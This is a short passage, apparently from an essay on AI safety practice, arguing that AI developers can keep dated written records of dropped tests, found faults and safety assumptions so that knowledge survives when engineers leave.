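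Written records are the cheapest of these measures and don't depend on anyone staying. They already help functional safety assessors finish assessments in days. An AI developer could record each test it dropped, each fault it found and each assumption behind a safety decision, with a date for rechecking the assumption. AISI's judgement about internet access would have been a good one to schedule for rechecking. After a departure, a new engineer could learn in a week what their predecessor had found out over two years. The new engineer would still have to earn the executives' trust, and somebody else would have to supervise the junior engineers.
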